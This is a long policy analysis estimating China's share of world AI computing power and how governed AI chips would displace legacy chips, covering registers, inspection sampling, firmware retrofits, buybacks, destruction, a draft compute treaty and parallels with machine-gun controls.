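Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 range from 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese customers hold just over 5%, or about 1 million H100 equivalents, including legal imports and Huawei's chips but not smuggled chips. Adding smuggled chips and those from small Chinese makers brings the total to 1.8 to 2 million, close to the 10% in the customs-based estimate. The highest estimates also include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

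ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria added up all of these sources:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest item and the one with the least evidence. To estimate their number, Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, such as a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce the estimate. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

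In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated China's chip stock from the work its AI systems do. Corvino estimated that answering users' requests, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and similar work keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If 55% of the chips set aside for this work are active at any moment, China needs about 431,000 H100e for it. Corvino added another 128,000 for training, a figure scaled up from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised by half for suspected under-reporting. This brings the minimum to roughly 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any time, which implies a total stock of 2.8 million.

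Corvino and Zakaria didn't share their results until both had finished, and Corvino quotes Zakaria's total as 2.7 million. Their agreement makes it unlikely that China has as few as 300,000 H100e or as many as 20 million. It doesn't show that the true figure is near 2.8 million, because Corvino's result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. At 30% the answer is 1.9 million, and at 10% it is 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and the range other people commonly propose, and that assumption alone accounts for four-fifths of the chips in the final figure.

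Applying the 20% also counts some idle time twice. It allows for training chips that sit idle between runs, but the 128,000 is already based on those chips running only four months a year. Corvino also describes the 20% as a share of the chips China has purchased, whereas over a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's estimate is 1.8 million, a million below Corvino's.

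An official Chinese figure gives some support to the lower number. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December 2026 that data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the data centre's other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. This is more than double ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips, although it may include most of an additional year's deliveries. China's total at the end of 2026 is therefore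 probably well above 2.8 million H100e.

### What a regulator could find out by asking

An American regulator could learn about most of the world's stock of AI chips by writing to six companies. The five hyperscalers account for 71% of it, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, accounts for about 3%. The regulator could also ask who rents the chips, which would narrow the largest uncertainty in the estimates for China. For this reason, Zakaria calls for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

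Epoch AI can't fully break down the ownership of about 4 million H100e. Some of the owners are sizeable neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, and would be easy to contact. To find the others, the regulator would have to start with Nvidia's sales records, which may not name the final owner because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors. The records also list smuggled chips under whoever first bought them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

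The table is based on an assumed stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The last two rows are not additional shares of that total, because smuggled chips are already counted in the rows above and Epoch AI's count left out most small Chinese makers.

| Owner | H100e | Share | How an American regulator could count the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | One letter |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9 million | 46% | Four letters |
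| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 3% | One letter |
| Neoclouds, other companies, universities and governments | 4 million | 21% | Many letters, after tracing sales through resellers |
| Chinese customers (legal imports and Huawei chips) | 1 million | 5% | Nvidia's and AMD's records for imports; Beijing's help for Huawei chips |
| Holders of smuggled chips in China | 0.3–1.6 million | Already counted | Investigation |
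| Customers of small Chinese makers | 0.2 million | Mostly uncounted | Beijing's help |

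## Estimating how fast governed chips outweigh old ones

If a rule required a mechanism on every AI chip sold from 1 January 2027, nearly all of the roughly 50 million H100e in the world on that day would be legacy chips. Their share of the total would then fall as makers sold governed chips. How quickly it fell would depend on how fast sales grew and how many of the new chips had a working mechanism.

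### The turnover formula

Let S be the world's stock of AI computing power on the day the rule takes effect. Suppose yearly sales grow by a factor g, and have done so for long enough that the stock grows by g each year too. If nobody retires any chips, the stock after T years is S × g^T. Legacy chips still provide S of that, and makers have sold the remaining S × (g^T − 1) since the rule began. If a fraction c of the new computing power is governed, the ungoverned total is

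S + (1 − c) × S × (g^T − 1).

Dividing by the whole stock, S × g^T, gives

ungoverned share = (1 − c) + c/g^T.

The second term shrinks every year. The first is a floor that no amount of waiting removes.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The table uses that figure, and its last column shows what happens if sales stay level from the day the rule starts.

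| Years after the start | All new compute governed (c = 1) | 90% governed (c = 0.9) | All governed, but sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 35% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 11% | 18% |

With c = 0.9, the ungoverned share never falls below 10%. Even with perfect compliance, a regime that needs 99% coverage has to wait five years unless it also addresses the old chips.

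The last column needs a different calculation. When a stock grows smoothly by 2.5 times a year, the annual rate of sales at any moment is ln 2.5, or 0.92, times the stock. If sales then stay level for three years, they add 2.75 × S, and the legacy share is 1/3.75, or 27%. The actual ratio of sales to stock is close to 0.92. In Epoch AI's data, makers sold 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of 15.6 million a year, when the total stock was about 16.5 million.

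### Whether growth will continue

How quickly legacy chips shrink as a share of the stock depends heavily on the stock's growth rate, and estimates of that rate have already come down. In January 2026 Epoch AI put it at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At 3.3, legacy chips would fall to 2.8% of the stock after three years. But that average includes 2023, when ChatGPT and the H100 made quarterly sales grow about sixfold. Epoch AI now sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. These aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in its reported sales for the quarter ending in July.

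Money is the main reason to doubt that growth of 2.5 times a year can last. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Four more years at the current rate would multiply the computing power sold annually by 39, so even if its price fell by three-quarters, annual spending would have to reach about $10 trillion. If every new chip were governed, legacy chips would probably make up between 6.4% and 27% of the stock after three years, and planners should not rely on the lower figure.

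Old chips lose importance faster on some measures than on others. If the world's capacity for running AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in Epoch AI's index, old chips would provide about 1% of it after three years.

### How quickly new sales become governed

The formula treats c as constant, which is reasonable if the law bans the sale of ungoverned chips from a certain date. If makers instead introduce the mechanism with a new chip design and keep selling the old one, c starts low and rises.

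Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell chips gives an idea of the pace. In the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell sales began, Hopper chips still made up 59% of the computing power Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's figures. Their share fell to 23%, 13% and 5% in the next three quarters, and was 21% for all four quarters combined. A governance mechanism introduced with Blackwell would therefore have covered 79% of the computing power Nvidia sold in that first year, and about 95% in the year's final quarter.

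This is only a modest setback for the governed share of the stock, but it amounted to 1.5 million H100e of additional ungoverned chips from one company, when the market was much smaller than it is now. The transition may also have been unusually quick, because buyers wanted Blackwell chips for their much greater speed. A new design whose main novelty was a governance mechanism would not replace its predecessor so easily.

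### The old chips are still there

If a rule began in January 2027, legacy chips might make up only 6.4% of the world's computing power three years later, but they would still total 50 million H100e, minus any their owners had retired. At 40% utilisation, 50 million H100e is enough for about 170 training runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 100 days.

If some new chips escape the rule, the ungoverned pool grows. With c = 0.9, it would rise from 50 million to 123 million H100e in three years, while its share of the stock fell from 100% to 16%. A government that reported only the share would announce 84% coverage even though evaders could draw on almost two and a half times as much computing power as on the first day. A worldwide training cap depends on the absolute amount, which falls only when chips break or their owners stop using them.

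### How long chips last

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation states that AI hardware generally lasts for several years and that the exact figures are controversial. Companies' accounts are of limited help because accountants spread a chip's cost over an assumed useful life, and the chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

Failure rates in large clusters overstate how quickly AI chips are lost, because most failures occur outside the GPU. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, but this includes cables, network cards and other parts that technicians can replace. Faults in the GPU's processor or memory caused just under a third of all interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, that is one such fault per 30 GPUs per year, or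 about 3%. Even if every such fault destroyed a GPU, about 90% of the chips would still be working after three years.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2% to 5% a month. If all those failures were permanent, between 16% and 48% of the hardware would survive for three years. But many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, which suggests that the hardware usually returned to service. An owner hiding chips might find such repairs harder to get, so secret clusters could shrink faster than legal ones.

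Chips can also become too unreliable for large training runs while remaining good enough to answer users' requests or fine-tune a model. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, where tackling recurring faults cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the developers excluded them from large runs.

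A chip's time at the frontier is usually shorter than its physical life. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that recent generations stay at the frontier for roughly four years. In December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still used mainly Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

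A detailed calculation by Epoch AI gives almost the same result. For each chip design, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest of its day. The median for five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and the method slightly overstates the lifespan because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. For a wider set of notable models, the longest gap was 6.5 years.

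Future chips may stay at the frontier for less than four years, since IFP expects frontier lifespans to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three. That would help a regime that governs only the moving frontier, because legacy chips would stop mattering sooner. It wouldn't help a regime with a fixed limit, because an H100 can do as many operations in 2032 as it could in 2022.

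Retirement would also come late, because most of the stock is young. At growth of 2.5 times a year, 60% of the world's computing power comes from chips sold within the past year and 84% from chips sold within the past two. If every chip stopped working exactly four years after its sale, 84% of the legacy computing power would still exist two years into the rule, and 60% after three years. The remaining 60% would disappear during the fourth year.

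### Scarce power and scarce chips

Owners normally keep a working chip in use for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, which can be a very long time. IFP lists a median rental price of $3.76 an hour for a server with eight V100s, which Nvidia first released in 2017. The server draws at most 3.5 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 35 cents an hour.

The comparison changes if a data centre can't get more power, because an old server then uses electricity that could earn more in a newer one. By IFP's figures, an owner earns $1.07 an hour per kilowatt from V100 servers, $2.21 from H200 servers and $2.73 from B300 servers. At $43,000 per chip, B300s cost about $23,000 per kilowatt. If they were always rented out and there were no other costs, an owner who replaced V100s would recover the purchase price in about a year and a half, while replacing H200s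 would take five years to pay off. Scarce power is therefore a strong reason to remove chips from 2017 or 2020, but a weak reason to remove Hoppers such as the H200, which provide far more of the legacy computing power.

A shortage of new chips, by contrast, keeps old ones in use. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Customers who can't get a new chip will rent an old one, which keeps its price up and gives its owner a reason to keep running it. If power and new chips are both scarce, an owner may want to replace old servers but be unable to get new ones.

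A chip removed from a data centre can still be used elsewhere unless someone destroys it. The owner can sell it, possibly to a buyer who is harder to monitor and has cheaper electricity. Scarce power in Virginia could therefore move legacy chips to places where power is plentiful, rather than taking them out of use.

### Delays before the clock starts

The formula measures time from the day new chips must have a working mechanism, which can be long after governments decide they want one. Until then, every chip sold adds to the legacy stock. If that stock grows 2.5-fold each year, a delay of D years multiplies it by 2.5^D, so a two-year delay multiplies it by 6.25.

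The length of the delay depends on the mechanism. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes an operating licence that needs only new firmware, and roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. For mechanisms hardened against determined attackers, CNAS estimates 18 months to four years. The table applies these delays to a stock of 50 million H100e.

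| Delay | What might take this long | Legacy stock multiplied by | Legacy stock at the start (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A robust firmware licence | 1.6 | 79 million |
| 18 months | Hardened mechanisms, fastest estimate | 4.0 | 198 million |
| 2 years | Illustration | 6.25 | 313 million |
| 4 years | Hardened mechanisms, slowest estimate | 39 | 2 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation that would require the $10 trillion of annual spending. Slower growth would shrink the multiplier but also slow the turnover afterwards. If sales stayed at their present level, a two-year delay would still almost triple the legacy stock.

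Delaying a rule makes the share of legacy chips much higher on a given calendar date. With c = 1 and steady growth, a rule that began in January 2027 would bring the legacy share down to 6.4% by January 2030. If the same rule began two years later, the share on that date would be 40%. Delay does not change the share a given number of years after the start, because S cancels out of the formula.

Some published timetables overlap and can't simply be added together. The one Ansari repeats already includes four years for new chips to spread, so adding three years of turnover would count much of that period twice. Legislation does add to the total, because a bill has to pass and chipmakers then need time to comply.

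Waiting four years for a hardened mechanism, instead of six months for a firmware licence, would leave about 25 times as many legacy chips. But if owners could break the firmware licence, the chips sold with it would be ungoverned in practice, and starting early would have achieved little. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that attacks would probably be difficult on chips with a few common hardware security features. That may be adequate when the owner is a commercial cloud company, but it is much less reassuring when the owner is a state that can take the chips apart.

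CNAS suggests saving time by mandating the security features before anyone needs them and leaving them unused. Governments could then spend the following years negotiating what the mechanisms should enforce while the governed share of chips grew. Buyers would have to accept hardware that someone might later use to restrict them, so part of the political argument would happen earlier, without being settled.

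### Buying ahead of a deadline

A known deadline gives buyers a reason to stock up on ungoverned chips. If they bring forward all the purchases they would have made in the first three months of the rule, the legacy stock grows by 26%, as it would if the government had delayed the rule by three months. Under the formula, its share after three years is then 8% instead of 6.4%.

A rush on that scale would be hard to arrange while demand already exceeds supply, because makers couldn't produce three extra months' worth of chips on request. Stockpiling is also expensive for ordinary companies, because a stored chip earns nothing and better ones come out every year. A customer with nothing to hide loses little by waiting for a governed chip, provided the mechanism doesn't slow it down or raise its price much.

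Buyers who expect the rule to restrict them have the strongest reason to pay extra for ungoverned chips. In a shortage, they could outbid others for the last of these chips without changing the total number. Even a small rush could therefore leave more of the legacy stock with the people the rule was meant to restrain.

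## Registering, retrofitting, buying back and retiring existing chips

If a rule began in January 2027, roughly 50 million H100e of legacy chips would already exist. New sales will shrink their share of the total but won't remove any of them. To reduce ungoverned compute, a government has to find these chips, track them and decide what to do with each kind.

### Building a register

The first step is a census of existing chips, based on sales records. Chip makers know how many chips of each model they shipped, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro know who bought the finished machines. Scher and colleagues propose collecting both sets of records for the past few years.

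Owners then declare which chips they hold. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a register might list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it runs. The draft treaty would also record how the chips connect to one another.

Officials can then compare the two lists by serial number. If a number appears in the sales records but no owner has declared it, investigators can try to trace the chip. If two owners declare the same number, one of them may have a copied label or may have sold the chip without reporting it. Inspectors next visit a random sample of the declared chips to check whether they are there. After these checks, the government can decide which chips to leave alone, modify, move, buy or destroy.

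Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration, because a register is cheap to run and chips that look harmless now may need closer oversight later. They would also register data centres, chip factories and some chip-making equipment, so that inspectors have places to look for undeclared chips.

### What a census would miss

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres and already have to keep records for export controls.

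The ownership data mostly support this, since the five hyperscalers and SpaceX hold about 74% of the world's AI computing power. The remaining chips are harder to count. If a census of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 missed a tenth of the 4 million held by smaller owners and all of the roughly 660,000 smuggled into China, it would still cover about 95% of the total. This assumes that Chinese owners declared everything they had bought legally. That coverage would be ample for overseeing known developers but poor for enforcing a worldwide cap, because the missing million H100e could do about 36 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days.

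Aarne and Petrie are much less confident about states. They think it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre, because it may be able to make companies under its authority falsify their records. This seems right, but falsifying records would be easier for some governments than others. The Chinese government could ask Huawei to leave chips off its books. The US government could ask Nvidia to do the same, but the false figures would also have to match those of TSMC in Taiwan and of the two or three companies that make most high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that leading AI chips need.

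Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, and that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. If they are right, a census taken soon would miss fewer chips than one taken after governments have a reason to hide them.

### What random inspection can find

Suppose inspectors check 1% of all registered chips, chosen at random, and an owner has secretly moved 500 of them. Each moved chip has a 99% chance of not being in the sample, so the chance that inspectors find at least one missing is

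1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

The chance of catching the owner depends on how many chips the owner moved and hardly at all on the size of the register. It is 95% for 300 moved chips, 63% for 100 and 39% for 50. If 100 chips stay missing and inspectors draw a new sample every quarter, the chance of catching the owner within a year rises to 98%. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for testing new chips for tampering, where sampling one in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

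The formula assumes that inspectors pick each chip separately. They would more likely pick whole servers, and 500 chips fill only about 63 eight-chip servers. A 1% sample of servers would catch the owner 47% of the time, and inspectors would have to check 5% of servers to get the chance back up to 96%. If all 500 chips came from one data centre and inspectors visited 1% of data centres, the chance would fall to 1%.

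Inspectors also have to confirm that they are looking at the right chip. An owner can copy a label, so it is safer to have the chip sign a message with its built-in key. Inspectors should give little warning before a visit, or an owner could replace missing chips with ones borrowed from another site.

Inspectors who sample from a list of registered chips can discover that a listed chip is missing, but they can't detect chips that were never registered. If a state declares a million chips and keeps another 100,000 off the list, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

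Finding undeclared chips requires other methods. One is to subtract the registered and destroyed chips from the number produced and investigate the gap. Another is to look for buildings that use as much power as a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres, and interviewing the technicians who install cooling equipment. They also propose whistleblower programmes, since even a secret project needs many staff.

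### Options for registered chips

| Option | What it requires | Who pays | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in place under registration | A current register and repeated random inspection | Owners for the paperwork, governments for the inspectors | Inspectors can't find a listed chip |
| Retrofit by firmware | An update from the maker, an owner who installs it, and servers to check the replies | Mostly the maker and the government | The chip stops replying or never starts |
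| Move into monitored sites | Transport, spare space and power, inspectors | Owners, or governments that subsidise the move | Fewer chips arrive than left, or clusters turn up elsewhere |
| Buy back or trade in | A better offer than the chip's rental income | Governments, or makers through discounts | Few owners sell |
| Destroy verifiably | Supervised destruction, proof of the chip's identity, a certificate | Governments through compensation, or the owner | A chip listed as destroyed turns up in use |

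Whether to register, retrofit, buy back or retire a chip depends as much on its owner as on the chip itself. A hyperscaler's H100s in a known data centre can stay where they are, with a firmware update if one is available. Inspecting a university's 30 old H100s costs far more per chip, so it makes more sense to move or buy them. Broken chips are cheap to buy, and their owners lose little by giving them up. Investigators have to find smuggled chips before any of these options is possible.

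Registering a chip in place makes its owner accountable for it. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse, but on its own it does not change what the chip can do. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding tamper-resistant cameras, which would let inspectors watch a cluster between visits without seeing what it computes.

### Retrofitting chips after sale

Some legacy chips could get a location check through new firmware or other software. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official said that the company's location check would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation. Nvidia was examining options for Hopper and for Ampere, the older generation that includes the A100. Its service now monitors Hopper chips too, though without signed attestation.

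Outside researchers make stronger claims about the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that location verification was successfully demonstrated on H100s, with Google's cloud service providing the servers that timed the replies. James Petrie, who designed the secure usage meter, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. He pointed to Nvidia documents that describe the secret key as stored on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, makes a similar argument about modern GPUs. The evidence is strongest for the H100, because the check has been run on it. For the A100, the only evidence is Nvidia's statement that it was looking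 into the matter.

If Petrie is right, a common objection to the Chip Security Act is much weaker for these chips. The bill would give makers 180 days to comply, and critics say major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. A firmware update needs no new design, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months.

Estimates of the cost vary but are all small. IAPS thinks a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The top of that range is about the price of 500 used H100s. The estimates may differ because a scheme that only has to show that chips are outside China needs fewer servers than one that locates chips anywhere.

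The method's weak point is that owners have to install the update. Scher and colleagues would bundle it with security patches, which would persuade many ordinary owners but not a state-run project. They also don't expect the security of current chips to withstand a state's attempts to break it. A register makes the method more useful because officials know which chips should be replying. When one stops, they can send someone to find out whether it has failed, lost its connection or been moved.

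An H100 with new firmware counts as governed if the rule requires only a location check, but if the rule requires workload verification that a hostile owner can't defeat, someone would also have to modify the hardware. Aarne and Petrie hope that makers could recall some fraction of existing chips and fit them with the guarantee processor. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips.

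A recall would take chips out of service while demand is high. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the October price in an index of actual rentals. At that rate, losing an H100 for a month would cost its owner about $2,000. Recalling a million of them for a month would cost owners about $2 billion, not counting the cost of modifying the chips.

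Scher and colleagues suggest a much cruder modification, which is to connect chips with slow network cables. Training requires far more communication between chips than answering users' requests does, so the chips could still run existing models but would be of little use for a large training run. This works on any legacy chip, but inspectors have to make sure nobody puts the fast cables back.

### The price of a million H100s

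Barkr, a firm that values collateral for lenders, puts the resale price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the trading platform Stoa, lists $25,860. Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* reports $15,000 to $20,000 for retired chips of this class.

At Barkr's prices, buying a million H100s would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. A million chips is a quarter of the Hopper chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, but only 2% of a world stock equivalent to 50 million H100s. Buying the whole stock at the same price per H100-equivalent would cost $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion, more than the world's current annual capital spending on AI.

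The smaller buy-back would cost 5% or 6% of a year's spending on new chips, if makers sell 30 million H100e in 2026 and so raise the stock from 20 million to 50 million. A B300 costs about $43,000 and is worth 2.5 H100e, so new computing power costs roughly $17,200 per H100e, and 30 million H100e would cost about $516 billion. The share may be somewhat higher, because Google and Amazon probably pay less than Nvidia's prices for chips of their own design.

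This is affordable for a large government, but owners may refuse to sell at the market price. An H100 that earns $2.74 an hour all year brings in $24,000 before electricity and other costs, almost as much as its resale price. An owner with a working data centre and waiting customers would want considerably more than that price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open until August or September 2026.

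Waiting for old chips to get cheap is risky too. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) cites Silicon Data figures showing that the H100 had lost less than half its price in four years, while the B200, a Blackwell chip, was selling for 58% more than at its launch a year earlier. The A100 had fallen to a quarter of its original price, but that took almost seven years.

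High prices in China make buybacks harder. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found B300 servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. A government that bought chips back at American prices would mostly attract owners who would never have sold to a smuggler. Registration should therefore come first, because an owner who has to account for each serial number takes a much bigger risk by selling to a smuggler.

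A trade-in may work better than cash while new chips are scarce. Nvidia could give customers who hand in H100s an earlier place in the queue for governed chips. Customers would lose little computing time and get more work out of the same electricity. At current prices, $27,500 of credit buys B300s with the computing power of about 1.6 H100s, so a trade-in would increase the world's total computing power while reducing the ungoverned part. Part of the system needed to collect old chips already exists. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that matches sellers of used chips with buyers.

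### Verified destruction

Destruction is the only option in the table that is certain to reduce ungoverned compute permanently. But it wastes a machine that someone would pay $25,000 for, so it is hard to justify for working chips unless the goal is a strict worldwide cap.

An owner could explain a missing chip by saying it broke and was thrown away, and a broken chip could be repaired and used in an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues would therefore treat every broken or surplus chip as if it worked until inspectors had supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. They would also forbid owners to salvage or resell parts without permission. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

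Inspectors still have to establish which chip they are destroying. A working chip can prove its identity by signing a message, but a broken one can't, so an owner could put a false label on scrap and keep the real chip. Factory markings inside the package or the maker's repair records might help identify broken chips, and a large number of them from one owner would also be suspicious.

### The draft treaty's rules for existing chips

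The strictest plan for the existing stock is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, which contains detailed rules on who may keep which chips and where. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken partly from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

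The treaty covers any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Exactly 16 H100s are exempt, so a company could keep two ordinary eight-chip servers in a building, but a third would bring all 24 chips under the treaty. Some chips reach the memory limit first. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them exceed it.

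Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone networks them to work on a task together. The last condition is meant to stop people from splitting a large cluster into many small ones and training across them.

Within the 120 days allowed for gathering larger groups of chips into declared sites, governments would also have to submit a register of those chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice. Owners could keep their chips, but clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to larger sites, where their owners would use them remotely. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could generally stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing,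 its owner would have to switch it off.

The treaty text gives governments 120 days for all covered clusters, but Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, expect the smallest to take up to two years. They expect to find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They acknowledge that working in stages may give states more time to hide chips.

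Shortages of space and power could delay relocation further. Moving 100,000 H100s out of small clusters would require about 140 megawatts at the new sites. Barkr reports that shortages of grid capacity and other supplies have delayed about half of the data centres planned for 2026. Governments could switch off the displaced chips until the new sites are ready, but they would then have to compensate the owners or face their opposition.

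Another objection is that the treaty is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. A government that expelled the inspectors would have everything it needed for a large training run. By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and at the same rate they would reach 10^26 in 12 days. If the world had dismantled its chips and factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the risk to keep today's AI services running, and rely on other states being willing to intervene. Twelve days is very little time for sanctions to work, so the intervention would probably have to be physical.

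Gathering chips into known sites makes such an intervention easier, which the drafters consider an advantage. A government asked to sign may disagree, because it would be giving its rivals a list of targets. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into commercially or militarily sensitive buildings, although the draft allows less intrusive methods there.

Critics may also worry about the power this gives to governments, which would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because a single company or state that controlled a superintelligence could become unaccountable. People who think superintelligence is a serious near-term possibility will find this persuasive, but others will see a very expensive and intrusive programme for policing computers. Scher and colleagues concede that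 there isn't yet the political will for it.

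## How earlier controls dealt with existing stocks

Laws and treaties on guns, chemical weapons, refrigerants and the material for nuclear bombs also had to deal with existing stocks. Some let owners keep what they had, while others paid owners to give it up or ordered its destruction. Unlike any rule for AI chips, most of these laws and treaties have decades of results.

### American machine guns: register and freeze

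American civilians have had to register machine guns and pay a tax on them since 1934. In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring newly made ones. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a civilian who lawfully held a machine gun before 19 May 1986 may keep it or transfer it to someone who meets the legal requirements. The Tenth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, noted that this capped civilian ownership at its earlier level.

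In another appeals ruling, *United States v. Bridges* (2025), the Sixth Circuit accepted the government's figure of 175,977 machine guns for the capped stock. Small Arms Review, a trade publication, put the total about 4% higher in an article headlined *182,619*. The federal firearms agency, ATF, has far more machine guns on its register because police forces and licensed dealers can still get new ones. Its *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024) lists 782,958, up from the 630,019 that Guns & Ammo magazine reported around 2020. Anyone who judged the freeze by this growing total would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

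The freeze made civilian machine guns very expensive. By the Boise Gun Club's rough figures, an M16 rifle that cost $1,200 in 1986 now sells for $25,000 to $40,000, while general prices have not quite tripled. An owner with that much money in a registered gun has good reason to look after it and keep its papers in order. Guns & Ammo counts only two homicides with legally owned machine guns since 1934, one of them committed by a police officer. The magazine is a partisan source, but even if the true number were many times higher, registered machine guns would account for very little of American gun crime.

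Criminals found another supply in conversion devices, small parts that turn an ordinary semi-automatic gun into a machine gun and can be made with a 3D printer. According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, the number of these devices that police recovered and the agency traced rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, although police also got better at recognising them. The defendant in the Sixth Circuit's case had fired at a police car with a converted pistol.

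AI chips can't be made on a 3D printer, so illegal manufacture is much less of a worry than it is for guns. The closest equivalent of a gun conversion device would be a method for disabling a chip's governance mechanism, since that also turns a legal product into a forbidden one. If such a method spread, even a perfect register of legacy chips wouldn't help much.

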